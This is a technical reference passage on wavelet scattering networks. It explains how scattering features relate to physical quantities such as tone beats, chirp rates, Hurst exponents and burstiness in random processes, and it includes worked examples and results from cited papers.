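Learning the pairing can change what a feature measures. Suppose that all the training signals are sinusoids with a period of 8 samples and random phases, each recorded for 16 samples. Values 8 samples apart are always equal, so the algorithm pairs them, and every first-layer difference is zero. The difference-to-sum ratio would have given the frequency if neighbouring samples had been paired, but it is now also zero and no longer measures the frequency.

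If the network later receives a sinusoid of another frequency $\omega$, the mean-size formula for a gap of 8 samples gives the ratio $|\tan 4\omega|$, which several frequencies can produce. Assuming that the network pairs neighbours would give a wrong frequency. To read a learned network, we need to know the pairing in every layer as well as how the algorithm works, because networks trained on different parts of the data may have different pairings, and then the feature with a given number measures different things in each.

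### Two images with the same order-1 features

In a network of complex wavelets, the modulus discards the phase of every wavelet output, but this step alone loses almost no information about the signal. Bruna and Mallat cite a proof that, for suitable wavelets, the local average and the unaveraged envelopes determine the signal, and that the reconstruction is continuous. The envelopes contain much redundant information about the phases because these wavelets overlap and the network applies them at every position. A single Haar network has no such redundancy because each layer has the same number of outputs as inputs.

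The loss comes mainly from the final average. Bruna and Mallat show two images that look very different but have the same order-1 features when the average covers the whole image. Their order-2 features differ, and are larger for the image whose wavelet outputs are sparse, with a few large values and many near zero.

A Haar network reproduces the effect with four numbers. The signals 5, 1, 3, 3 and 4, 2, 4, 2 have these features:

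| Signal | First-layer differences | Order 0 | Order 1 | Order 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1, 3, 3 | 4, 0 | 12 | 0 and 4 | 4 |
| 4, 2, 4, 2 | 2, 2 | 12 | 0 and 4 | 0 |

Both signals vary by the same total amount between paired neighbours, but in one all the variation is in a single pair, while in the other it is spread evenly across the pairs. Order 1 measures the total, and order 2 measures how unevenly it is distributed.

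Adding order 2 separates these examples, but different signals can still have the same features. Inverting a scattering network exactly would also require the unaveraged envelopes after the last layer, which the network does not output. These envelopes are small, but Bruna and Mallat explain that the error from omitting them accumulates as one works back through the layers. Texture synthesis uses this ambiguity to generate new images whose features match those of a photograph.

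### Why deep layers respond little to low frequencies

Deeper layers recover part of what averaging discards, but each layer receives less of the signal than the one before. An envelope varies more slowly than the oscillation it encloses, so the modulus moves energy towards low frequencies. The final average captures the slowest part of the envelope and only the rest goes on to the next wavelet, so almost no energy remains after enough layers.

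Waldspurger (2016), in *Exponential decay of scattering coefficients*, turned this picture into a bound. Let $U[p]f$ be the signal $f$ after all the wavelet-and-modulus steps on a path $p$, before the final average, and let $|\hat f(\omega)|^2$ be the energy of $f$ at frequency $\omega$. For paths of $n\ge2$ steps, the total energy satisfies

$$\sum_{|p|=n}\|U[p]f\|^2\ \le\ \int|\hat f(\omega)|^2\left(1-e^{-2\omega^2/(ra^n)^2}\right)d\omega.$$

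The constants $r>0$ and $a>1$ depend on the wavelets and on the width of the average. The factor in brackets limits how much each frequency can contribute to layer $n$. It is 86 percent at the frequency $ra^n$ and 2 percent at a tenth of that frequency. The range of low frequencies that contribute almost nothing grows by a factor of $a$ with each layer.

A value near zero in a deep layer is therefore weak evidence about the signal. The envelope may have no structure at that scale, or the signal may contain only frequencies too low to reach the layer with any strength. Waldspurger concludes that this is why applications can neglect high orders, and suggests redesigning the deep layers where high orders seem desirable.

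The theorem requires that the wavelets do not amplify the signal overall, that they respond more strongly to positive than to negative frequencies, and that their response shrinks slightly faster than linearly as frequency approaches zero. Waldspurger lists Morlet wavelets among those the theorem covers, but the response of the usual Morlet wavelet shrinks only linearly, so strictly speaking it does not meet the last condition. She leaves open whether that condition is necessary.

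Haar wavelets are real, so the theorem does not apply to them. High-order features still tend to be small in a Haar network, because taking an absolute value reduces the variance of its input. For a Gaussian variable with mean zero, the variance falls to $1-2/\pi$, or about 36 percent, of its original value. Cheng and colleagues fed Gaussian noise into a five-layer network. After normalisation, the five types of order-1 feature had a combined variance of 1.8, or 0.36 each on average, while the single type of order-5 feature had a variance of 0.012. Cheng and colleagues leave out orders above 4 when they classify images.

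### Separating classes and naming quantities

A network can lose much information about a signal and still support an excellent classifier. In *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) measure this ability with a simple classifier that multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and assigns a class according to the sign of the total. They define the separation capacity as the largest number N such that, for almost any choice of N signals, the classifier can produce at least half of all possible divisions into two classes when given suitable weights for each division.

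With two independent features, the capacity is 4. The classifier can then produce 8 of the 16 ways of assigning two labels to four signals. Häberle and Bölcskei prove that the capacity is twice the number of independent directions in which the features vary, counted over whichever set of inputs with nonzero volume gives the fewest. Adding a feature that is always a weighted sum of the others does not raise the capacity.

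The result explains an advantage of the modulus over its square. Suppose a filter passes $R$ neighbouring frequencies out of $M$. The squared modulus contains only frequencies that are differences between those $R$, so its outputs span at most $2R-1$ dimensions. The modulus is not a polynomial, and its outputs span all $M$ dimensions as long as $R$ is at least 2. For $M=25$ and $R=5$, the outputs of the squared modulus span at most 9 dimensions, while those of the modulus span all 25.

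Häberle and Bölcskei also computed the capacity of complete three-layer networks for signals of 25 complex values, without reducing the outputs between layers:

| Nonlinearity | Filters with bands of equal width | Wavelets |
|---|---|---|
| Squared modulus | 84 | 805 |
| Modulus | 301 | 860 |
| Sigmoid | 565 | 2,869 |
| Hyperbolic tangent | 1,723 | 3,188 |

Averaging inside the network lowers the capacity if it removes some frequencies completely, and discarding some of the samples can lower it too. A network needs such steps to become insensitive to shifts, so a designer has to trade capacity against insensitivity to shifts.

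Real signals often occupy only a small part of the space of possible inputs. For example, a signal family with three parameters is a three-dimensional set, however many samples each signal has. In *Separation Capacity of Scattering Networks on Low-Dimensional Datasets*, Häberle and Bölcskei (2026) extend the theory to such sets for networks without pooling whose nonlinearity is a power $z^d$. If each signal combines $s$ building blocks, the outputs of one first-layer filter span at most $\binom{s+d-1}{d}$ dimensions, regardless of the signal's length. With three blocks and squaring, the maximum is 6.

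The upper bounds favour filters that respond to enough of the frequencies present in the data, and the lower bounds favour filters that do not shrink some directions of variation much more than others. These bounds do not apply to the standard scattering network because the modulus is not a power of $z$.

A high capacity does not guarantee that any feature is readable. Replacing two features $u$ and $v$ by $u+v$ and $u-v$ leaves the capacity unchanged, because the classifier can adjust its weights. But if $u$ was a known quantity and $v$ was not, neither new feature is known. Häberle and Bölcskei also point out that the capacity does not depend on the size of a feature, provided it is not zero. A deep feature too weak to measure in noise counts as much as a strong one.

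Conversely, a feature may be perfectly readable but separate signals poorly. If a network output only the signal's energy, we would know exactly what the feature measured, but the network's separation capacity would be 2, the lowest possible value above zero.

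## Two tones and harmonic sounds

In a Morlet network, a steady pure tone produces almost no order-2 features because its envelope is constant. Two steady tones close in frequency do produce an order-2 feature, which indicates how far apart their frequencies are. Piano tuners use the same effect. Two strings vibrating at 440 and 446 Hz (cycles per second) sound like one tone that swells and fades six times per second, and the tuner adjusts one string until these beats slow down and stop.

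*One or Two Components?* (Lostanlen, Cohen-Hadria and Bello, 2020) works out how a scattering network responds to such a pair. Numerical examples in this section without a named source were calculated for this report.

### How an order-2 feature picks up beats

Suppose a first-layer wavelet covers both tones. Let $f_1$ and $f_2$ be their frequencies in hertz, $c_1$ and $c_2$ their strengths after the wavelet, and $\varphi$ the phase difference between them. The filtered signal is

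$$c_1e^{2\pi i f_1t}+c_2e^{i(2\pi f_2t+\varphi)},$$

and its squared modulus is

$$c_1^2+c_2^2+2c_1c_2\cos\!\big(2\pi(f_2-f_1)t+\varphi\big).$$

The two original frequencies have disappeared, leaving a constant and a term that oscillates at their difference. For 440 and 446 Hz with $c_1=c_2=1$ and equal phases, the result is $2+2\cos(2\pi\cdot 6t)$, which swings between 0 and 4 six times per second. A second-layer wavelet tuned to about 6 Hz responds to this oscillation, while one tuned to 50 Hz does not.

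With eight wavelets per octave, the first-layer band around 443 Hz is about 55 Hz wide, far too broad to separate the tones. The second layer can still measure the interval between them because its wavelets are much longer. Andén and Mallat note that scattering features measure frequency intervals accurately but not where those intervals lie. For example, the pair 434 and 440 Hz gives nearly the same order-2 feature as 440 and 446 Hz.

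The feature can't tell us whether there are "really" two tones. For equal strengths,

$$\cos(2\pi\cdot440t)+\cos(2\pi\cdot446t)=2\cos(2\pi\cdot3t)\cos(2\pi\cdot443t),$$

so the same samples also describe a single tone at 443 Hz with a changing strength. The strength peaks six times per second rather than three because the 3 Hz cosine reaches its largest size twice per cycle.

Lostanlen and colleagues square the modulus, but the standard network does not. Without squaring, the envelope of two equal tones is $2|\cos(2\pi\cdot3t)|$, the same rectified wave that complicated the Haar features of a sinusoid. Its strongest oscillation is still at 6 Hz, but it also has weaker ones at 12 Hz, 18 Hz and so on.

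### Dividing by the parent feature

An order-2 feature alone is hard to read because it grows with the loudness of the sound as well as with the beats. Its parent is the order-1 feature that uses the same first wavelet, and it measures the mean strength in that band. Dividing by the parent gives a normalised feature. For two tones, Andén and Mallat found that it is approximately proportional to

$$|\hat\psi_{\lambda_2}(f_2-f_1)|\;\frac{c_1c_2}{c_1^2+c_2^2}.$$

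The first factor is large when the second wavelet's frequency matches the difference between the tones' frequencies. The second factor depends only on the ratio of the tones' strengths. It is 0.5 for equal tones, 0.4 if one is twice as strong as the other, and 0.1 if one is ten times as strong. Playing the recording twice as loud doubles both the order-2 feature and its parent, so the normalised feature stays the same.

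A single normalised feature mixes the two factors, but comparing features with the same first wavelet and different second wavelets separates the factors. Across these features, the position of the peak gives the difference in frequency between the tones, and its height gives the ratio of their strengths. The features don't show which tone is stronger, because swapping $c_1$ and $c_2$ leaves them unchanged.

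The formula uses an approximation of the square root that works best when one tone is much weaker than the other. For tones of equal amplitude, the 6 Hz oscillation of the envelope is 0.67 times the mean, whereas the approximation gives 0.5. For an amplitude ratio of ten to one, the exact and approximate values agree to within about 1 percent.

Lostanlen and colleagues propose the normalised feature as a criterion for whether a listener would hear two tones interfere. Their version still depends on loudness because they square the modulus in both layers. Doubling the amplitude multiplies the order-1 feature by 4 and the order-2 feature by 16, so the ratio grows by a factor of 4. Dividing by the square of the order-1 feature would fix this.

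### Three conditions for a visible beat

The interference appears only if three conditions hold:

- The tones have similar strengths after the first wavelet.
- One first-layer wavelet covers both of them.
- The difference between them is large enough for the longest second-layer wavelet to resolve.

The third condition follows from the length of the wavelets. A wavelet tuned to a frequency difference $\Delta$ lasts about $Q/\Delta$ seconds, where $Q$ is the number of second-layer wavelets per octave. It must fit within the averaging window of length $T$, so $\Delta$ has to be at least about $Q/T$.

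Lostanlen and colleagues print the inequality for this condition in reverse, so that the difference must be small. This must be a misprint, because the difference must exceed about $Q/T$ according to their description of a plot of the ratio. The printed version would also allow two tones with identical frequencies, which do not beat.

The table below assumes eight wavelets per octave in the first layer, one in the second, and a window of one second.

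| Tones | Ratio of strengths | Order-2 feature | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 440 and 446 Hz | 1 to 1 | Strong at 6 Hz | All three conditions hold |
| 440 and 446 Hz | 100 to 1 | Almost none | The weaker tone barely changes the envelope |
| 440 and 660 Hz | 1 to 1 | Almost none | The tones fall into separate bands |
| 440 and 440.5 Hz | 1 to 1 | Almost none | One beat lasts two seconds |

The features depend on the network's settings as well as on the sound. With only one wavelet per octave in the first layer, a single band would cover both 440 and 660 Hz, and an order-2 feature at 220 Hz would appear. The slow beat in the last row also makes the order-1 feature rise and fall from one window to the next.

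Andén and Mallat demonstrated the effect with two notes at 600 and 675 Hz, played first together and then one after the other. With a window of about half a second, the order-1 features of the two versions were very similar, but the order-2 features at 75 Hz were large for the chord and disappeared when the notes were played separately.

### Three tones and their phases

A third tone adds two more frequency differences. For example, tones at 440, 446 and 453 Hz differ by 6, 7 and 13 Hz. A second-layer wavelet that covers both 6 and 7 Hz produces an envelope that beats once per second, and an order-3 feature detects this beat. Andén and Mallat therefore describe order 3 as measuring "intervals of intervals".

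If two pairs have the same difference, their beats can reinforce or cancel each other. Take a tone of strength 1 at 440 Hz with two side tones of strength 0.25 at 434 and 446 Hz. If all three are in phase at time 0, the envelope is $1+0.5\cos(2\pi\cdot6t)$, a tremolo (a regular variation in loudness) at 6 Hz. Its square is

$$1.125+\cos(2\pi\cdot6t)+0.125\cos(2\pi\cdot12t).$$

Shifting only the middle tone by a quarter of a cycle leaves

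$$1.125+0.125\cos(2\pi\cdot12t).$$

The 6 Hz term has vanished, although neighbouring tones still differ by 6 Hz. The mean is the same, so a network with a squared modulus gives the same order-1 features for both sounds. The second sound is close to a vibrato, in which the frequency wavers while the strength stays almost constant. For three or more tones, an order-2 feature therefore measures how the envelope fluctuates and cannot be treated as a list of the frequency differences.

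### How many layers a periodic sound needs

A periodic signal repeats after a fixed time. It consists of harmonics, which are tones at whole-number multiples of a fundamental frequency. A sustained violin note or sung vowel is nearly periodic. Lostanlen and colleagues prove that if the harmonics span $M$ octaves, all features beyond order $M$ are zero.

The theorem assumes an idealised wavelet that responds only to frequencies within one octave. The squared modulus contains only the differences between these frequencies, and two tones in the same octave differ by less than half of the higher frequency, so the highest frequency in the signal falls by more than half at each layer. For a fundamental of 100 Hz and harmonics below 1,600 Hz, which span four octaves, the highest possible frequencies after the first three layers are 700, 300 and 100 Hz. After the fourth, only a constant is left,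 and any further wavelet turns it into zero.

Waldspurger's bound is weaker but applies to far more signals and wavelets. It shows that low frequencies contribute little to deep layers, though it does not give an order at which the features vanish.

The simplest interesting case has three harmonics with strengths $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$. The first octave contains only the fundamental, and the second contains the other two. If the ideal wavelet responds equally throughout its octave, the features are

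$$c_1^2,\qquad c_2^2+c_3^2,\qquad c_2^2c_3^2,$$

where the last one is of order 2. From these we can work out the two strengths in the upper octave but not which harmonic has which. One Haar layer loses the order of a pair in the same way.

With standard wavelets and a plain modulus, the features do not stop so abruptly. A Morlet wavelet has no sharp frequency cutoff, so it also passes some frequencies outside its octave. The plain modulus adds new frequencies, such as the 12 and 18 Hz oscillations in the envelope of two equal tones. These two oscillations fall in the same octave and can beat with each other, which produces a small order-3 feature even though the signal has only two tones.

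### 2,500 synthetic notes

The formulas for single features soon become complicated when a note has many harmonics, so Lostanlen and colleagues also examined whether all the features together reflect the parameters of a sound. They synthesised 2,500 harmonic tones, varying the fundamental frequency, how quickly the harmonics weaken towards high frequencies, and how much the odd and even harmonics differ in strength. The last parameter matters for the sound of a clarinet, for example, whose low notes have weak even harmonics.

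They described each tone by 37 scattering features and applied Isomap, an algorithm that maps data into a few dimensions. Isomap connects each tone to its nearest neighbours in the space of features and measures the distance between any two tones along these connections. It then places the tones in three dimensions so that the distances between them match the measured ones as closely as possible. Its input does not include the parameters.

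The tones formed a three-dimensional grid whose directions matched the three parameters. Lostanlen and colleagues made the same plot with two other sets of features. One was the output of Open-L3, a neural network trained to match audio to video, which gives more than 6,000 features per tone. The other was a set of 12 mel-frequency cepstral coefficients, a standard summary of the broad shape of a sound's spectrum. Neither separated the three parameters as cleanly.

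The plots were judged by eye, and no error was reported for any parameter. A regular grid suggests that the parameters could be recovered from the 37 features together, but it does not show which parameter, if any, a single feature measures. It is also a poor guide to performance on other tasks, since Open-L3 did better at classifying environmental sounds.

### Tremolo, attacks and the human voice

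Andén and Mallat give a more direct reading for sounds that follow the classical model of speech:

$$x(t)=a(t)\,(e\star h)(t).$$

Here $e$ is a source, such as the regular pulses of the vocal cords, $h$ is the resonance of the throat and mouth, and $a$ is the loudness over time. They show that the order-1 features, divided by the average size of the signal, are proportional to the strength of the resonance near each harmonic. For the normalised order-2 features, they find

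$$\frac{S_2x(t,\lambda_1,\lambda_2)}{S_1x(t,\lambda_1)}\approx\frac{|a\star\psi_{\lambda_2}|\star\phi(t)}{a\star\phi(t)}.$$

The feature depends only on the loudness curve $a$, not on the pitch or the resonance, and measures how strongly $a$ varies at the rate $\lambda_2$. A note that starts gently produces large features only at low rates, while a sharp attack produces them at higher rates as well. A tremolo produces a peak at its own rate, and the peak's height shows how deep the tremolo is.

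A tremolo at 6 Hz and two notes 6 Hz apart both give a peak at 6 Hz in the band of the fundamental. In the bands of the higher harmonics, the tremolo keeps the same rate, while the two notes beat faster. For notes at 440 and 446 Hz, the second harmonics are 880 and 892 Hz, which beat at 12 Hz, and the third harmonics beat at 18 Hz.

The formula holds only when each first-layer band covers a single harmonic. With eight wavelets per octave and a voice pitched at 120 Hz, bands above roughly 960 Hz cover more than one. Neighbouring harmonics then beat at 120 Hz, and the order-2 feature near that rate reflects the pitch of the voice instead of a change in loudness. The meaning of a path can therefore depend on the voice and, for the same voice, on the band.

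For a whisper or another noisy source, Andén and Mallat derive the same reading plus a random error. The loudness variation must be large compared with

$$\sqrt{\frac4\pi-1}\;\sqrt{\frac{\lambda_2Q_1}{\lambda_1Q_2}},$$

where $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ are the numbers of wavelets per octave in the two layers. In a band at 2,400 Hz with $Q_1=8$ and $Q_2=1$, this is 0.07 for variations at 6 Hz but 0.30 at 100 Hz. Slow changes in the loudness of a noise are thus much easier to read than fast ones.

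They checked both cases with six artificial sounds. Three had a pitch of 600 Hz and three were noise. In each group, one sound had a smooth attack, one had a sharp attack and one had a tremolo. The order-2 features of each noise resembled those of the pitched sound with the same loudness curve.

### The speed of a glide

Ordinary scattering has difficulty with a chirp, a tone whose frequency rises or falls steadily, as in a siren or many bird calls. In a scalogram, an image of the signal's strength in each frequency band over time, a chirp appears as a sloping line. The slope gives the chirp rate, the number of octaves the tone covers per second. The ordinary network processes each band separately and then averages over time. It detects a brief pulse in each band but loses the order of the pulses, and therefore the slope.

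In *Joint Time-Frequency Scattering*, Andén, Lostanlen and Mallat (2018) delayed each frequency band of a speech recording and a click by a different amount. This turned the click into a chirp, but the ordinary scattering features changed by only 7 percent for the speech and 9 percent for the click.

Their joint scattering transform replaces the second-layer wavelet with a two-dimensional one that spans both time and frequency. This wavelet looks like a patch of parallel stripes on the scalogram, sloping up or down. Each wavelet has a rate, in cycles per second, and a scale, in cycles per octave. With these wavelets, the features of the two altered sounds changed by 41 and 90 percent.

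A set of stripes responds most strongly to a line with the same slope. Andén and colleagues prove that, for a chirp whose frequency doubles $\alpha$ times per second, the largest features lie approximately where

$$\frac{\text{rate}}{\text{scale}}=|\alpha|,$$

and the direction of the stripes gives the sign. For a chirp that rises by 4 octaves per second, these are the features with 8 Hz and 2 cycles per octave, 4 Hz and 1 cycle per octave, and so on. The approximation fails for stripes with a high rate and a low scale.

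This is a closed form for the chirp rate, and unlike the Haar features of an exponential, it distinguishes rising from falling. Picking the largest feature gives only a coarse estimate. When neighbouring wavelets differ by a factor of two in rate and scale, the available slopes are also a factor of two apart, so a finer estimate requires comparing the sizes of neighbouring features.

In *Differentiable Time-Frequency Scattering on GPU*, Muradeli, Vahidi and colleagues (2022) tested parameter recovery on 4,096 synthetic chirps. The chirps covered every combination of 16 starting frequencies (512 to 1,024 Hz), 16 tremolo rates (4 to 32 Hz) and 16 chirp rates (0.5 to 4 octaves per second). They estimated each chirp's parameters by averaging those of the 40 other chirps with the most similar features.

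All the feature sets recovered the starting frequency well. Ordinary and joint scattering estimated the tremolo rate at between 0.75 and 1.5 times its true value, but Open-L3 and the mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs) did not represent it faithfully. Every set except the MFCCs estimated the chirp rate at between 0.75 and 1.25 times its true value.

The design of the test explains how ordinary scattering recovered the chirp rate despite the argument above. Every chirp covered about two octaves, so a faster chirp was also shorter. Doubling the rate halves the time the tone spends in each band, so it roughly halves the order-1 features. Ordinary scattering could therefore recover the rate from the duration, without detecting any slope. A fairer test would vary the duration and the loudness independently of the chirp rate. The test sounds also had no noise, and each had close neighbours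 on the parameter grid.

Muradeli and colleagues found that the map from ordinary scattering lost the tremolo rate with eight wavelets per octave but preserved it with one. At 4 octaves per second, a chirp crosses an eighth of an octave in 31 milliseconds, which is only an eighth of a tremolo cycle at 4 Hz. It crosses a full octave in 250 milliseconds, or one whole cycle. Joint scattering could use eight wavelets per octave because its second-layer wavelets combine several of these narrow bands.

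### Recovering the settings of a synthesiser

Later work has mostly used scattering features to compare sounds instead of reading parameters directly from them. In *Mesostructures*, Vahidi, Han and colleagues (2023) used a simple synthesiser that plays a rising series of short chirps. To find the settings behind a target sound, they started from a guess and adjusted the settings step by step to reduce the distance between the joint scattering features of the synthesised sound and those of the target, a process that required no training.

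The target sound had a modulation frequency of 8.49 Hz and a chirp rate of 1.49 octaves per second. From a starting guess of 4 Hz and 0.5 octaves per second, the method came close to these values, even when the two sounds were misaligned by up to 125 milliseconds. With a distance between ordinary spectrograms, it failed from the same starting guess and worked reliably only when the guess was already near the target and the sounds were aligned.

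This procedure finds the right settings because the synthesiser restricts the possible answers. *Musical Metamerism with Time--Frequency Scattering* (2026) points out that a two-layer joint network is not exactly invertible. The features alone therefore do not determine an arbitrary sound, although they may determine the two settings of a known synthesiser.

Mitcheltree, Lostanlen and colleagues (2026), in *SCRAPL*, trained a neural network to estimate the settings in one step. During training, they fed its estimates to the synthesiser and minimised the joint scattering distance between the resulting sound and the original. One of their synthesisers produces clouds of tiny chirps at random times, with one setting for their density and another for their slope. Training with the full joint scattering distance gave less than a quarter of the average error obtained with the best spectrogram distance.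 For the slope alone, the error was about thirteen times smaller. A network given the correct settings during training had half the error of the one trained with joint scattering.

Computing every path at every training step is slow, so Mitcheltree and colleagues developed a method that picks one path at random each time. It works better if it favours the paths that respond most to a synthesiser's settings. For a synthesiser with adjustable rates of tremolo and glide, favouring these paths reduced errors by 25 to 55 percent for tremolo and by 14 to 80 percent for glide. The favoured paths roughly matched the range of rates the synthesiser could produce. The selection method had no access to that range, so the match supports reading a path's rate and scale as physical quantities.

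Neural networks applied to spectrograms can also recover such settings. In *Interpretable Destination-Aware Synthesizer Modulation Recovery*, Liu, Cengarle and colleagues (2026) used one network to identify which of five controls, such as pitch or loudness, vary over time, and a second to predict the complete curve of each variation, which contains more information than a single rate. Liu and colleagues call the system interpretable because it outputs settings that a musician can adjust, although the networks' internal features have no known formula.

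Outside synthesisers, the true settings are usually unknown, and researchers often rely on the path alone. *WaveScat* (2026), a study of detectors for fake speech, measured how much each scattering feature contributed to a detector's decisions. The order-1 feature and the order-2 features at the highest and lowest modulation frequencies had the most influence. The analysis used a scale setting of $J=2$, which normally means an average over about four samples. At 16,000 samples per second, a common rate for speech, this window lasts a quarter of a millisecond, so even the lowest modulation frequency would be well above a thousand hertz. That is much faster than the changes in loudness that listeners hear as rhythm or tremolo.

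## Random processes and maps of the universe

Many signals are random. Two recordings of the same wind never match sample for sample, even if nothing about the wind has changed. A parameter of such signals describes the process, meaning the probability law that generates them, rather than any one waveform. The coefficient of an autoregressive process is such a parameter. Worked examples in this section without a named source are original to this reference.

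Each feature of a random process has an expected value, which is its mean over all the signals the process could produce. Bruna, Mallat and colleagues (2013), in *Intermittent process analysis with scattering moments*, write these values as

$$\bar S(j_1)=\mathbf E\,|X\star\psi_{j_1}|,\qquad \bar S(j_1,j_2)=\mathbf E\,\big||X\star\psi_{j_1}|\star\psi_{j_2}\big|,$$

where $\psi_j$ is a wavelet that lasts about $2^j$ samples and $\mathbf E$ stands for the expected value. The signal itself may wander off without limit, as long as its changes have the same statistics at all times. A wavelet's weights add up to zero, so its output depends only on these changes.

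Usually there is only one recording, so the network's average over time serves as an estimate of the expected value. The estimate approaches the expected value as the recording gets longer, but it has a random error that grows with the length of the wavelet. In a recording of 65,536 samples, a 16-sample wavelet fits 4,096 times without overlap, while a 1,024-sample one fits only 64 times. For Brownian motion, the continuous version of a random walk, each of these positions gives an independent value, and the typical error of their average is about 0.8 percent for the short wavelet and 6.5 percent for the long one. Two recordings whose features differ by 5 percent at the longer scale may therefore come from the same process. For this reason, Bruna and colleagues leave out the largest scales when they estimate parameters.

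### The exponent of a self-similar process

A process is self-similar if stretching time has the same effect on its statistics as multiplying its values by a constant:

$$X(st)\overset{d}{=}s^H X(t)\quad\text{for every } s>0.$$

The $d$ means that the two sides have the same probability distribution, not that they are equal for each signal. The number $H$ is the Hurst exponent. Brownian motion has $H=0.5$, so quadrupling the time doubles the typical distance it moves.

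The exponent has a simple closed form in the order-1 features. As in Andén and Mallat, let the stretched wavelets be $\psi_j(t)=2^{-j}\psi(2^{-j}t)$, which keeps the sum of the absolute weights the same at every scale. Substituting $u=2^jv$ in the filter gives

$$X\star\psi_j(t)=\int X(2^jv)\,\psi(2^{-j}t-v)\,dv\ \overset{d}{=}\ 2^{jH}\,(X\star\psi)(2^{-j}t).$$

The stretched time on the right does not affect the mean, because the statistics of the wavelet output do not change over time. Taking the modulus and the expected value leaves

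$$\bar S(j)=2^{jH}\,\bar S(0),\qquad \log_2\bar S(j)=jH+\log_2\bar S(0).$$

On a plot of $\log_2\bar S(j)$ against $j$, the features lie on a straight line with slope $H$. Doubling the signal moves the line up by 1 but does not change the slope.

The slope equals $H$ only with this normalisation. Wavelets whose squared weights have the same sum at every scale give a slope of $H+\tfrac12$. A Haar network adds its inputs without dividing, so a path that takes sums at every step except the last, where it takes a difference, gives $H+1$.

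For $H=0.5$, each doubling of the scale multiplies the feature by $\sqrt2$. A random walk with Gaussian steps of variance 1 comes close to this. Let the feature be the mean absolute difference between the averages of two neighbouring blocks of $m$ samples, which is a Haar wavelet with the right normalisation. Its expected value is $0.798\sqrt{(2m^2+1)/(3m)}$:

| Block length $m$ | Expected feature | Slope from the row above |
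|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.798 | |
| 2 | 0.977 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 1.323 | 0.44 |
| 8 | 1.850 | 0.48 |
| 16 | 2.608 | 0.50 |

The slope is too small at first because a walk made of separate steps is not self-similar at scales close to one step. A straight line fitted to all five rows has a slope of 0.43, and one fitted to the last three has a slope of 0.49. Bruna and colleagues drop the finest scales for similar reasons.

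The formula was checked on simulations of fractional Brownian motion, a family of Gaussian self-similar processes with $H$ between 0 and 1. When $H$ is below 0.5, an upward move tends to reverse, and when $H$ is above 0.5, it tends to continue. The slopes measured in the simulations matched $H$ at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8.

A stable Lévy process can produce the same slope in a very different way. It moves by jumps, some of them enormous, and a parameter $\alpha$ controls how common the large jumps are. Its order-1 slope is $1/\alpha$, so $\alpha=1.25$ gives a slope of 0.8, the same as for fractional Brownian motion with $H=0.8$. The slope reflects rare large jumps in the Lévy process, whereas in fractional Brownian motion it reflects moves that tend to continue. We cannot tell the two processes apart from order-1 features once we divide out the overall size of the signal.

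### Bursts and the second order

Fractional Brownian motion is about equally active at all times, while a Lévy process is mostly quiet with occasional intense bursts. Physicists call this burstiness intermittency. Bruna and colleagues measure it by dividing an order-2 feature by its order-1 parent, the same normalised feature that shows beats between two tones. For a random process, this quotient measures how much the activity at scale $2^{j_1}$ varies over times of about $2^{j_2}$. For a self-similar process, it depends only on the difference $l=j_2-j_1$, so the curves for all values of $j_1$ coincide when plotted against $l$. This gives a test of self-similarity that doesn't require knowing $H$. *Scattering Spectra Models for Physics* (2023) extends the idea from time series to fields such as images, using related features built from correlations.

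How fast the quotient falls with $l$ indicates how bursty the process is. If the activity has no long memory, doubling the length of the second wavelet makes it average over twice as many independent fluctuations. Its output then shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which gives a slope of $-\tfrac12$ on a log plot. Bruna and colleagues prove this slope for fractional Brownian motion with any $H$. If the process has rare large jumps, averaging smooths much less, because a single jump can dominate a long window.

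| Process | Slope of order 1 | Slope of normalised order 2 for large $l$ |
|---|---|---|
| Fractional Brownian motion | $H$ | $-1/2$ |
| Stable Lévy process | $1/\alpha$ | $1/\alpha-1$ |
| Counts of random events, scales far below the mean gap | 1 | 0 |
| Counts of random events, scales far above the mean gap | 1/2 | $-1/2$ |
| Multifractal random measure | 0 | 0 |

A rough argument and simulations, rather than a proof, support the order-2 slope for the Lévy process. The slope is $-0.2$ when $\alpha=1.25$, so order 2 clearly separates this process from the fractional Brownian motion that has the same order-1 features.

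For a count of random events, such as clicks of a Geiger counter, the scale at which the slopes change between the two regimes indicates the average rate of events. If events occur once every 10,000 samples on average, the change comes at scales around $2^{13}$. A wavelet at a much smaller scale rarely covers more than one event, while one at a much larger scale covers so many that their total behaves like Gaussian noise.

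A multifractal random measure is built by multiplying random factors at many scales, so busy periods contain quieter and busier periods of their own. A parameter $\gamma^2$ sets the strength of the bursts. With the wavelet that Bruna and colleagues use, the normalised order-2 feature levels off at about $0.82\gamma$ for small $\gamma$, or 0.16 when $\gamma^2=0.04$.

They estimated $\gamma^2$ by simulating the process with different parameter values and choosing the value whose features best matched the data, rather than relying on this one level. With 10,000 samples and a true value of 0.1, the estimates averaged 0.1 with a scatter of 0.009. A regression on ordinary wavelet averages gave 0.12 with a scatter of 0.03, and a specialised method for this problem gave 0.1 with a scatter of 0.013. This is a sound test of parameter recovery because it includes a comparison with a strong classical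 method.

### Turbulence and share prices

Fitting a parameter always returns a number, even if the signal belongs to none of the assumed families. Bruna and colleagues fitted three models to measurements of energy loss in a turbulent jet of helium gas. The fits returned $H=0.9$, $\alpha=1.98$ and $\gamma^2=0.09$, but a statistical test rejected all three models, with probabilities below one in a million.

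The data had an order-1 slope of $-0.25$ and an order-2 slope of $-0.2$. The model based on fractional Brownian motion could match the order-1 slope, but it predicts an order-2 slope of $-0.5$. The multifractal measure predicts an order-1 slope of 0. The Lévy model needs an $\alpha$ of about 1.3 to match both slopes, but the best fit to all the features was far from that value. The fitted parameters therefore had no clear physical meaning, although the slopes still described the data.

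Order-1 coefficients alone can fail to distinguish prices from Brownian motion. For the Euro-Bund, a heavily traded German bond future, the order-1 slope was 0.48, close to the 0.5 of Brownian motion. The order-2 slope was $-0.2$, compared with $-0.5$ for Brownian motion, because trading alternates between calm and hectic periods.

Morel, Rochette and colleagues (2022) compared six processes in *Scale Dependencies and Self-Similar Models with Wavelet Scattering Spectra*. Five of them, including Brownian motion and the S&P index of American shares, had the same power spectrum exponent. The power spectrum gives a signal's energy at each frequency. To tell such signals apart, they also divided the squared mean of the modulus by the mean of its square. This ratio is $\pi/4$, or about 0.79, for a Gaussian process and smaller if a few large values dominate. It was 0.61 for the S&P index.

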